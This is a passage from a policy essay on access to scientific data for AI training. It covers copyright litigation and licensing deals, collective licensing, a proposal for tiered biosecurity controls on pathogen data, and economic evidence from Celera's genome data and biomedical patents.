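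AI companies defend training as fair use and say they could not license everything anyway. The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for owners, quotes their submissions to the US Copyright Office in *Generative AI Licensing Isn't Just Possible, It's Essential*. OpenAI called licensing every work on the internet "effectively impossible". Meta warned of chaos as developers tried to find millions of owners, only to pay them "incredibly small" royalties because no single work matters much to a model. The Alliance answers that the companies have already copied the works and would rather not pay. Both sides can be right, since small royalties are a reason to avoid millions of separate negotiations but don't justify using the whole collection for free.

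Some of the legal risk depends on what a trained model contains. Researchers have extracted long passages of some books almost word for word from some models, so a court could treat such a model itself as an unlawful copy. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work easily. (Lemley has represented Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients in the field as of July 2026.) Models memorise best the text that appears many times in their training data, so famous novels are more likely to meet this test than ordinary journal articles.

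The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The judge had ruled that Anthropic could train on books but could not build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The settlement covered past downloads and did not license future training. It included only books with registered copyrights, so owners of journal articles received nothing. The sum indicates what piracy can cost other developers, but it does not set a price for training on lawfully acquired papers.

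A settlement between Elsevier and Meta might look quite different, and some researchers already oppose one. David Hansen of Authors Alliance told Hochstrasser that "many academic authors in this class will not be enthusiastic" about having Elsevier represent them, since many boycott the company over its business practices. Hansen fears a deal that would license Elsevier's content to Meta for training but bring little benefit to the people who wrote it.

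A judge would have to approve any settlement that bound other members of the class and could refuse, as a federal judge did in 2011 with a settlement over Google's book scanning. Academic authors had objected to that settlement, and the judge rejected it partly because it would have authorised future uses well beyond the copying in dispute. Court approval gives less protection to scientists who have signed their copyright over to Elsevier, because the company can license those articles to Meta without a class action.

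### Licences for scientific papers

Elsewhere, publishers are already selling access. On 6 October 2026 six publishers, including Sage, the BMJ Group and the Chinese collection Wanfang Data, agreed to share more than 20 million research papers with Redpine, a Swedish start-up that supplies AI companies with material not available to the public. Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026) reports that Redpine will pay both the publishers and the authors each time an AI system uses a paper. Paying authors is unusual, and it addresses part of Hansen's complaint. Redpine's software lets an AI agent query a licensed collection and pay immediately, at a price based on tokens, the small units of text that language models process (The Next Web's *Redpine raises €6.8M led by NordicNinja to build a licensed data API* (2026)). The company is small,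 having raised €9 million by April 2026.

Most recent deals are for retrieval. EBSCO, which supplies databases to libraries, promises publishers in *Bring Publisher Content Into AI Workflows* that AI systems will fetch their articles on demand without storing them or training on them, and that publishers will be paid for each use. The physics publisher IOP Publishing signed a licence in September 2026 with Cashmere, which connects publishers to AI applications. The licence covers only use by models that have already been trained, and Holst (2026), in *Cashmere and IOP Publishing to expand access to trusted physical sciences research*, presents protection against unauthorised training as one of its benefits. A developer who wants to train a new model on the same papers still has to negotiate.

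Publishers say the copies they sell are better than those a crawler collects. A scraped PDF can lose the structure of its tables, and a copy made three years ago will not show a later retraction. The publisher Wiley converts articles for its AI gateway into formats that keep the citations, context and evidence of peer review, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Publishers Weekly's *The Stealthy Startup Promising Better AI Publishing Licensing Deals* describes how Cashmere breaks books and articles into a structured form it calls an "omnipub".

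This seems plausible, especially for retrieval. But the descriptions come from companies selling a product, and none includes a measurement of how much the licensed text improves a model's performance. The advantage also comes from the file being well structured, and an owner could provide such a file for free. PubMed Central, a free archive run by the US government, already distributes many open-access articles in machine-readable form.

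The deals also help American owners argue against fair use, because market harm counts against it and the deals show that a market for AI licences exists. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, notes the paradox that a fair use ruling will determine whether developers need licences, while the feasibility of licensing may influence the ruling. Publishers therefore have a reason to sign deals even at modest prices.

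### Who can afford to buy

The objection that licences favour large companies is especially strong in science, where a few publishers own so much of the literature. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* argues that these publishers would have the stronger position in any negotiation, and that eventually only rich institutions could be able to build models on the literature. Exclusive agreements, which Macpherson and Tumadóttir already see on the wider web, would make this worse, because a rival could not buy access at any price.

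Some publishers also compete with the developers who need their permission. Elsevier's AI research platform, LeapSpace, now includes content from more than 1,500 publishers and societies, according to Research Information's *Elsevier expands LeapSpace content and adds independent AI advisory board*. AIP Publishing (2026), which publishes physics journals, joined in November. The platform is convenient for scientists because it covers much of the literature, but it also gives Elsevier, the largest owner of papers, a reason to refuse permission to a university that hopes to build a competing tool, or to charge it heavily.

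Owners can point to signs that the market is more open than this suggests. Sage joined Wiley's gateway in 2025 and Redpine's scheme a year later, so neither has exclusive access to Sage's journals. Silverchair, which hosts journals online, has begun a pilot that gives AI assistants access to several independent publishers through one connection. Silverchair's Stephanie Lovegrove Hansen (2026) explains in *Silverchair launches multi-publisher MCP pilot, expanding access to research from independent publishers* that each publisher keeps its own access rules. Through the pilot, small publishers can reach AI users without joining Elsevier's platform.

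Paying per use also spares small buyers a large upfront fee, but only if they want the papers for retrieval rather than training. Suppose each use of a paper costs ten cents. A laboratory whose model retrieves 30 papers to answer a question pays $3. A laboratory that wants to train a model on all 20 million papers pays $2 million, which Google could easily afford but most university departments could not.

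### Collective licensing

Collective licensing is the owners' main answer to the problem of too many negotiations. Owners assign the right to license their works to one body, which sells developers a single "blanket" licence covering all the works and divides the fee among the owners. Music societies have long done this for radio and concerts. The International Center for Law & Economics attributes the appeal to lower transaction costs, since one contract replaces thousands, but warns that significant hurdles would remain.

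Such bodies already sell some AI licences. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* lists the Swedish music society STIM, the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States and the Copyright Licensing Agency in Britain, but finds such licences still rare in the EU. In March 2026, the European Parliament called on the Commission to encourage voluntary collective agreements. Parliament also wants courts to presume infringement when a developer does not disclose its training data, unless the developer proves otherwise. In *Collective Management*, Gervais and Finlay (2026) consider these organisations "uniquely equipped" to help owners earn money from AI. Their paper appears on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center, which would gain from such licensing.

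Dai and colleagues argue that individual rights would not protect creators even if negotiation cost nothing, because a dominant AI company can pay each of them less than the work is worth, and they will then put less effort into it. In their model, the most original creators lose the most because the company prefers representative data. They therefore support a collective body that bargains for everyone, which can demand a better price and divide it according to each creator's contribution. They assume that this body knows those contributions and serves its members faithfully, and they regard the model as a first step. The model's prediction about originality may not hold in science, where a developer could well value a rare measurement more than another typical one.

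Stronger bargaining by owners raises prices for some buyers. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes from its own model that a group licence may cost more than the separate licences added together. Cournot's result, in which joint selling lowers the price, applies when the buyer needs all the works. In the earlier pricing example, every project needed all nine databases, so one seller was better than nine. If any one of the nine would do, the owners would compete, the price would fall to the cost of supply, which is zero in the example, and every project would go ahead. A collective selling all nine would charge 0.50 and price out half the projects. Collective licensing should therefore help most with measurements that scientists have to combine, and could make general scientific text more expensive than it would be if publishers competed.

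Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, has long doubted that collective licensing for AI could work. RightsTech's *Copyright and AI* (2024) quotes her as saying that Congress would have to create the system and that she had her "greatest doubts" about its feasibility. She explained that earlier schemes covered particular kinds of work and uses that exploited their expression, which training does not do. Stephens, who disagrees with her, lists more of her objections in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*. The licence would have to cover every form of content, somebody would have to decide whether repeated training on a work counts as one use or several, and administration would be very expensive.

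By November 2025 she was discussing it as a possible compromise, in a lecture outlined in *Generative AI* (Samuelson, 2025). Her full assessment appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the journal's special feature on law and AI, reports that she examined licences, payments fixed by statute and levies on commercial AI products, and found the transaction costs prohibitive. In her view, large publishers may negotiate successfully for themselves, but individual authors face such high costs that collective licensing is not feasible without some intervention.

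Her objections are weaker for journals than for the whole web, because articles are one kind of work, almost all of them have a permanent identifier, and a few publishers own a large share. But a collective scheme would depend on those large publishers, which need it least. Elsevier can negotiate alone, and a blanket licence without its journals would leave a large gap in most fields.

Dividing the money would also be harder in science than in music, where collecting societies pay songwriters who live partly on royalties. A scheme that paid copyright holders would mostly pay publishers, and one that paid authors would reward people who did not write for the money. Partly for this reason, *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* favors a copyright exception for models trained on scientific literature, including commercial models.

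The economist Joshua Gans proposes letting developers train on anything without permission, with creators whose losses passed a threshold able to claim later the profits they would have made if the AI had never existed. Brinsa (2026), who describes the plan in *Involuntary Credit*, objects that a novelist with a shrinking income would have to pay experts to prove the loss. Most journal authors would have no lost profits to claim, so in science the claims would come from publishers, who can afford the experts.

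## The argument for withholding hazardous scientific data

Some biosecurity specialists, who work to prevent deliberate and accidental outbreaks of disease, would withhold a small share of biological data from most AI developers, even those willing to pay for it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed plan, which sorts data on viruses into levels of risk, with stricter access rules at each higher level. A companion article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

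In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins (Kaelber, 2026, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*). The cases are evidence that some people seek such help, but not that a model's answers would have made them dangerous. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 report on AI and bioweapons from the research institute RAND, says that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). The case for withholding data therefore mostly concerns future models.

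### How scientific training could add to dangerous capability

AI could give novices abilities that now require training, and it could also help experts do things nobody can do yet. Bloomfield, a law professor, discussed both dangers in an interview with Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security.

The worry about novices mainly concerns language models. The knowledge needed to misuse biology is scattered across many papers and textbooks, most of them harmless on their own and written for readers who already know the field. A model trained on all of them can combine the relevant findings, explain the jargon and suggest why an experiment failed, which is the same help a student new to virology wants. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter warning of a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode", according to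 Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Misuse also takes practical skill and materials, which reading does less to provide, though RAND's researchers are studying whether AI agents could reduce the expertise required.

For experts, the worry is specialised models. A model trained on genomes learns which sequences are biologically plausible. If it is also trained on measurements of variants' effects, it may predict the effects of untested mutations. Knowing which mutations would let a virus escape existing antibodies would help a vaccine designer, but also someone trying to make such a virus. Sequences designed by AI can also evade traditional screening, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). Companies that make DNA to order typically compare each order with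 a list of known pathogens, and a new design may resemble nothing on the list.

### Why control the data as well as the models

A developer cannot oversee how people use an open-weight model after releasing it. Leaving dangerous data out of the model's training is a weak safeguard on its own, because a user who has the data can add it back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new material. Some of the proposal's authors did this with Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, using viral sequences that its developers had excluded.

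Dangerous data on how a pathogen behaves are harder to obtain than a model or the computing power to run it. Reading a virus's genome is now cheap, but learning how a mutation affects transmission or disease requires living cells or animals, safe facilities and skilled staff. One common method, deep mutational scanning, produces what biologists call functional data by making thousands of variants of a protein and measuring how well each one works.

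Bloomfield and colleagues focus on functional data because cells and organisms are so complex that a genome alone seldom shows how easily a virus will spread. A model would have to learn that from measurements. They concede that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that their levels would need revision if models could generalise well enough from sequences. If their assumption holds, controls on data could even help open science, because developers could publish models with less worry if nobody could easily get the data needed to make them dangerous.

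Controls on high-risk data would have to come before publication because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can recall the data once it is on the open web.

### Five levels of pathogen data

The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, which depend on what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
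|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Proof of the user's identity |
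| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, with work in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with work in a secure environment |

Two datasets about the same virus can belong to different levels. The plain genome of an influenza strain would be BDL-1, while measurements linking its mutations to its spread between mammals would be BDL-3 or BDL-4. The seemingly light controls on BDL-1 data include a limit on bulk downloads, which affects AI developers more than most biologists because training requires large amounts of data.

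The *Science* article's answer to advocates of open science is that nearly all biological data would stay unrestricted, at BDL-0. It says that unfettered access has generally served science and society well, and that governments should regularly reassess the restrictions. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with co-author Jassi Pannu, gives an estimate of 1% for the share of data that would be restricted. Though small overall, that share could include most of the data some virologists work with.

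More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a meeting marking the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers endorsed controls in general rather than the framework's specific levels, although Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework itself.

Researchers produced much of the data at the upper levels to help stop disease. Vaccine developers use measurements of immune escape to choose which strains to target, surveillance teams use them to judge whether a new variant is dangerous, and doctors need to know which drugs a virus resists. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

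*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia that otherwise praises the proposal, examines how it would have worked in early 2020. The exemption would have freed data on the new virus once officials accepted that the outbreak was significant, but in the first weeks they were still trying to determine whether it was. The exemption might not have covered related viruses either, and vaccine designers relied on earlier work on the MERS coronavirus. Established coronavirus laboratories would probably have had approval already, so the delay would have fallen mainly on the many groups that first turned to coronaviruses that year.

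### Data that are already public

Most sequence and structure databases are open to everyone. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave them open and apply their rules only to new data. This makes the plan much more practical, since nobody has to retrieve copies from thousands of laboratories, but it would not stop someone from fine-tuning a model on the many genomes of human-infecting viruses already in public databases. The proposal's value depends on future functional datasets being much more informative than existing ones. That seems likely, because laboratories can test far more variants at once than they used to, but nobody knows how much more a model would learn from the results.

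The levels would also do little to stop a chatbot from explaining published papers to a novice. A developer can leave hazardous papers out of its training corpus, but a model with web access may still retrieve them. A paywall is a poor safeguard because it keeps out students without a subscription and lets in anyone who pays.

### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the classification rules and specify which virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data belong at each level. The scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool supplied by the board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the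 most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

The deadlines and appeals respond to experience at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, where committees control access to study participants' genetic data. These committees can take months to answer a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues also object to leaving oversight to the agency that funds the research, and want the rules to cover privately funded laboratories too. If Congress does not act, they would accept NIH rules as a start. In written testimony, Pannu (2025) instead asked Congress to have the White House's science office formalise data controls.

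A deadline for the committee helps only if scientists can tell which rules apply to them. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policies for asking whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, since researchers can argue about that indefinitely. Their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, which is at least as hard to judge. They call the levels preliminary and leave it to the board to produce objective definitions. Until it does, no one can say with much confidence how many projects the rules would delay.

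### Secure research environments

At the upper levels, most scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system of the kind that already holds many health records. Approved users can run programs on the data without receiving a copy of it, as they do with English patient records in OpenSAFELY.

Suppose a vaccine laboratory wants to train a model on measurements of how a virus escapes antibodies. Its members would prove their identities and sign an agreement to use the data only for that project. They would send their training program to isolated machines that accept no incoming internet connections. Where possible, the program would receive numerical summaries of the viral sequences instead of the sequences themselves. Before any results left the system, software or staff would check them for dangerous sequences and instructions. This check could be difficult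 because a vaccine design is often a modified viral protein, and the same result might be both useful and hazardous.

The laboratory could not take away the raw parameters of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Other groups would need separate approval to test or improve the model, and nobody could release it with open weights. These limits would hinder vaccine research, though less than having no data at all.

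Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing environments are unproven for large AI training runs, which may need special computing clusters or help from large cloud companies. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform, and user fees could then cover its running costs. A small laboratory might find those fees as hard to afford as a publisher's licence. Some of the proposed safeguards also need more research. Watermarks, hidden markers that would identify the source of leaked data, may not survive editing, and it may be impossible to hide sensitive data from the researchers who analyse them.

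### The Belfer Center's broader plan

In August 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Deterrence by Resilience*, a plan that covers far more than viruses. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) find that the United States has no government-wide framework for judging the dual-use risks of biological training data. They want Congress to create a central office to set common standards, store biological data and manage access to it. Accredited researchers would get faster access to higher-risk data. Developers of the most advanced AI models would have to disclose which categories of biological data they trained on, a requirement that Bloomfield and colleagues do not propose.

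The two plans differ over NIH's tiered system for human genetic data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider it a good model and would extend it to more of the datasets used in AI training. Bloomfield and colleagues also borrow from privacy rules, but they treat the system's delays as a warning.

The Belfer plan also treats biological data as a national security asset. It calls for the government to review foreign access to high-risk datasets and for the Commerce Department to consider export controls on some training data. The January 2025 export controls on certain laboratory instruments set a precedent, because the government adopted them partly to limit the datasets that rival countries could produce. But safety and competition call for different limits. A dataset on crop genes could be valuable to a foreign competitor without helping anyone start an epidemic, and an office responsible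 for both aims might restrict much more than the narrow band of data that Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that uncertainty about which data are dangerous is a reason to take precautions now. Since released data cannot be recalled, waiting for proof could well mean acting too late. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to keep restrictions narrow, because officials could justify closing almost any pathogen dataset by saying that nobody has shown it to be safe.

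Some supporters expect controls to increase the supply of useful data. Biological data are spread over more than 1,700 databases with different formats and access rules, according to a 2019 count cited in the Belfer report, and a common system could make them easier to combine. EBRC (2026), a memo from an American consortium for engineering biology, argues that managed access "makes opening data safe". Guerra wants large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, with tiered access to the parts most easily misused. Researchers could gain a good deal if institutions shared data that they now keep private because they have no safe way to release it, but the same system would only add a step to accessing data that would otherwise have been open.

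The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* focuses more on supplying data. It recommends that Congress fund the collection of new data, set standards that make the data ready for AI, and give researchers a single point of access.

### The American rules of 2026

The main new American rule restricts experiments more than data. On 20 July 2026, the White House's science office approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment, and could have serious consequences for society. Projects that might qualify need a recommendation from an independent review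 body, which should come within 90 days where practicable.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if software designs a new biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. It applies once a scientist proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. The science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Research institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the safety of research, but this general duty includes no system of data levels and no process for giving other scientists access.

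The ban may still reduce the supply of hazardous functional data, because laboratories will produce less of it if the government refuses to fund the work. The American Society for Microbiology says the policy covers categories of research whose loss would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Funding agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. Under the data levels, an approved vaccine team could still use dangerous measurements, but if the experiment is banned, the team has no measurements to use. Supporters of access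 controls can fairly call them the milder policy, although a government could adopt both.

### Research in other countries

If one country restricts its data, laboratories elsewhere can make the same measurements and publish them. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Withholding fails if any one holder releases the data, just as an anticommons project fails if any one of its many owners refuses permission. Suppose ten countries could each produce an equivalent dataset, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it closed. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

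Bloomfield and colleagues hope for an international agreement, because no country benefits from the spread of dangerous capabilities. They cite the Human Genome Project, in which countries agreed on rules for sharing data. The project is an awkward precedent for withholding data, because its members agreed to release their sequences quickly, ideally within a day. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend talks with China on the spread of AI-enabled biotechnology, modelled on earlier dialogues about nuclear terrorism.

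Without an agreement, the restricting countries would slow their own research and gain only temporary protection. They could keep a dataset from an attacker until somebody abroad repeated the measurements and published them. That might take months for a cheap laboratory test and years for a large animal study.

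## Evidence from patents and licences in biomedical research

A company called Celera controlled the only data on almost 1,700 human genes for up to two years, until somebody else repeated the measurements. An economist later measured what happened to research on those genes, and other economists have studied patents on genes, mice and laboratory methods. Together these studies are the most careful tests so far of the claim that exclusive rights hold back later science, although none of them concerns AI.

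### Celera's genome data

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and put every gene it sequenced in the public domain. Celera started its own sequencing in 1999 and published an incomplete draft of the genome in 2001. By 2003, the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Until then, scientists could get 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, only from Celera.

Celera had applied for patents on its genes but mostly failed to get them, probably because it did not yet know what the genes did. It relied on contracts instead. Anyone could view the data on Celera's website or order a free DVD after agreeing not to sell or redistribute them. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research and publish their results. The ban on redistribution let Celera also sell access to institutions. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year, and universities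 $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Anyone who wanted to develop a commercial product had to negotiate a separate licence.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared Celera's genes with others first sequenced in 2001. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications linking them to diseases or other traits, compared with 2.1 for the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

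This raw gap exaggerates the effect of Celera's terms. The public project had first targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising. Heidi Williams therefore adjusted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001 and for its position in the genome. After these adjustments, the shortfall for Celera's genes was about 12% of the average for publications, 22% for diagnostic tests and 28% for the likelihood of having at least a suspected link to a trait. Across all her methods, Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

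Two further tests address this problem differently. One tracks each gene over time to see whether research on it increased once it became public. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. After its release, a Celera gene had about 0.11 more publications a year, when the average gene had only 0.24, and the increase lasted.

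The other test is limited to Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes were released first. When the data ended in 2009, the genes released in 2003 still had fewer known links to traits. The two groups had similar numbers of publications per year by then, but the later group had not made up for the missing year. It fell behind even though everyone knew in 2001 that all the data would be public within two years.

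Heidi Williams suggests several reasons why such mild terms could put people off. A company that wanted a licence had to reveal its idea to Celera, which did its own research and might copy the idea. Academics faced less obvious obstacles, and one scientist was unsure whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her graduate students.

The study does not settle whether science would have been better off without Celera. After the company announced its plans, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers attributed the change to the competition. If the hope of selling data sped up the release of the whole genome, that gain could outweigh the loss on 6% of the genes. Publishers make a similar argument about the work that subscriptions pay for.

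### Patents on genes

Heidi Williams later examined gene patents with Bhaven Sampat of Columbia University. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. Simply comparing patented genes with unpatented ones would have made patents look helpful, because scientists were already publishing more about the genes that companies went on to patent.

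They could do this because the US patent office publishes most applications filed since late November 2000, including those it went on to refuse. Applicants must list the DNA sequences they claim in a standard format, and software can match each sequence to a gene. Of the 15,524 genes in the sample, the office had granted a patent on 4,858 and not on the other 10,666. Before 2001, scientists had published about equally on both groups and tested similar numbers of drugs related to each.

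The two groups remained similar afterwards. The estimates rule out, with 95% confidence, a rise or fall of more than 2% in publications or clinical trials. The result for diagnostic tests is less precise. The average likelihood of having a diagnostic test was 12%, and patented genes were 0.9 percentage points less likely to have one, though the true reduction could be as large as 17% of that average.

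Sampat and Williams checked this with a second method. Patent examiners differ in how readily they grant patents, and applications of the same type are assigned to them more or less at random, so some genes are patented mainly because their examiner was lenient. Comparing genes by their examiners' leniency also shows little effect, though with wider margins of error. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 9% in publications and clinical trials, but for diagnostic tests they rule out only a fall of more than 42%.

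The comparison would not detect scientists avoiding every gene with a patent application, because they would have avoided both groups. It also covers only applications filed after November 2000. Heller and Eisenberg were especially worried about patents on gene fragments, which the patent office granted less often in later years.

### Why closed data and gene patents had different effects

In economic theory, gene patents look much like Celera's contracts, since both let an owner demand a licence from anyone who develops a product. But a patent applicant has to disclose the invention. In this period, every DNA sequence claimed in a US application went into GenBank and other open databases that researchers use every day, whether or not the office granted the patent. Celera's sequences stayed out of GenBank because its terms prohibited redistribution.

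Comparing granted with refused patents tests the effect of needing a licence when the data are open to everyone, whereas the Celera study tests the effect of restricting the data themselves. Sampat and Williams think this difference plausibly explains why the results differ, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

In 2015 the economists Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman published a study of patents that had come before the US appeals court for patent cases, which assigns judges at random. When the court struck down a patent, later inventors cited it about 50% more often on average. The increase came from computers, electronics and medical instruments, with none in drugs. Striking down a patent removes the need for a licence but reveals nothing new, so the result for drugs is what Sampat and Williams would expect. The result for computers suggests that licences can be an obstacle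 even when the information is public. The increase also came entirely from patents owned by large companies, and striking these down led small companies to do more follow-on work.

| | Gene patent | Celera's data | Journal articles under a licence that forbids AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers add the material to an open database? | Yes | No | Not the articles |
| Whom does it bind? | Everyone | Those who accepted the terms | Subscribers by contract, everyone by copyright |
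| Can someone repeat the work and use the result freely? | No, the patent still applies | Yes | Yes, for the findings |
| How long does it last? | About 20 years | Up to two years | As long as the owner keeps the terms, within the copyright term |

Papers that AI models are not allowed to learn from are more like Celera's data than like a patented gene, but the 20 to 30% figure is not a forecast for scientific AI. Celera's restrictions ended when a large public project repeated its work. No such project is repeating the experiments reported in closed journals, so the loss could last longer. On the other hand, a language model can often learn a finding from another paper, whereas nobody could work out a missing gene sequence from other genes. The comparison is closest for specialised models that need a particular set of measurements.

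Celera turned to contracts only after its patent applications failed, which suggests that reforms weakening one form of protection may lead companies to adopt another. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that natural human genes could not be patented, partly because patents might "inhibit future innovation." Sampat and Williams point out that companies may respond by keeping discoveries secret. A law firm had already advised makers of diagnostic tests to consider secrecy after a similar ruling in 2012. If courts decide that AI training is fair use, publishers could similarly put more papers behind paywalls and stricter contracts, which could leave scientists with less access than they would have had under a licensing system.

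### Patented discoveries and DuPont's mice

Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, did find that patents reduced the use of published science. A scientist can both publish and patent a discovery, but the patent takes much longer, and the study made use of this delay. Murray and Stern collected all 340 research articles that the journal *Nature Biotechnology* published from 1997 to 1999 and found a US patent on the same discovery for 169 of them. On average the patent came about three years after the article, and until then other scientists often did not know that one was coming.

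For each of these patent-paper pairs, Murray and Stern could compare citations before and after the patent. Citations also change as a paper ages, so they used the unpatented articles to show what would normally happen. In simplified form, their main equation is:

log of expected citations in a year = the paper's usual level + effect of its age + effect of the calendar year + *ψ* × *granted*

Here *granted* is 1 once the patent is in force and 0 before, so a patent multiplies expected citations by e^*ψ*. Suppose, as an invented example, that patented papers drop from 12 citations a year to 9, while unpatented papers of the same age drop from 10 to 8.5. Citations fall to 75% of their earlier level for the patented papers and 85% for the others. Since 0.75/0.85 is about 0.88, the patents would account for a fall of about 12%.

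The actual fall in citations was just over 9% in the strictest version of the analysis and up to 17% in others. The published article, Murray and Stern (2007), reports a fall of about 10 to 20%. The effect grew with time, and four years after the grant, citations were more than 25% below their earlier average. When Murray and Stern left out the unpatented papers and relied only on differences in how long each patent took to be granted, they still found a fall of 14 to 17%.

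Citations fell more when the patent referred to many earlier patents. This fits the anticommons theory, since many such references suggest a crowded field where scientists might need several licences. But patents on research tools had no larger effect than other patents, although the theory implies they should. The fall was greatest for papers written entirely by university and government scientists. Readers may have assumed from the start that a company's discovery would be patented, so they learned nothing new when the patent was granted.

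This study also mainly tests the effect of exclusive rights rather than scattered ownership, because it matches each paper with a single patent. The papers come from one journal, and citations are an imperfect measure of use. A laboratory that uses a patented method without a licence might avoid citing the paper that describes it, so citations could fall more than research did.

Murray and Stern suggest that patents may work indirectly, for example through material transfer agreements, the contracts under which laboratories send each other cells, animals and other materials. This could explain why patents affected these papers but barely affected genes, even though both were public. Researchers can download a gene sequence, but they can make little use of many biotechnology discoveries without a mouse or a cell line that somebody has to supply. If these contracts caused the fall, it was another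 case of restricted access, though the lack of a larger effect for research tools is some evidence against this.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned the OncoMouse, a mouse that Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart of Harvard had engineered to develop cancer. Harvard patented it in 1988 and gave the chemical company DuPont an exclusive licence. DuPont demanded royalties on anything scientists discovered with the mice, asked to review their papers before publication and limited how they could share the animals with colleagues. Scientists protested for years. Harold Varmus, one of the leaders of the protest, later became director of NIH, which reached two agreements with DuPont that eased the terms for academic research. The first, in 1998, covered a related technique for altering mouse genes, and the second, about a year later, the OncoMouse itself.

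Murray and several co-authors used these agreements as a test, comparing papers about the affected mice with papers about other engineered mice. Heidi Williams reports that citations to the affected papers rose by 20 to 40% relative to the others. Murray's team also found evidence that the earlier restrictions had made research less varied.

The patents remained in force. Scientists gained easier terms for academic use, while companies still needed a commercial licence. The academic terms were less generous than they first appeared. The OncoMouse agreement required universities to sign separate contracts, and DuPont later told some universities that they could not use the mice in industry-funded research unless the funder bought a licence. The case suggests that owners can remove much of the burden on research without giving up their rights. Publishers, for instance, could drop the clauses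 that stop scholars from sharing AI tools.

### How researchers get round patents

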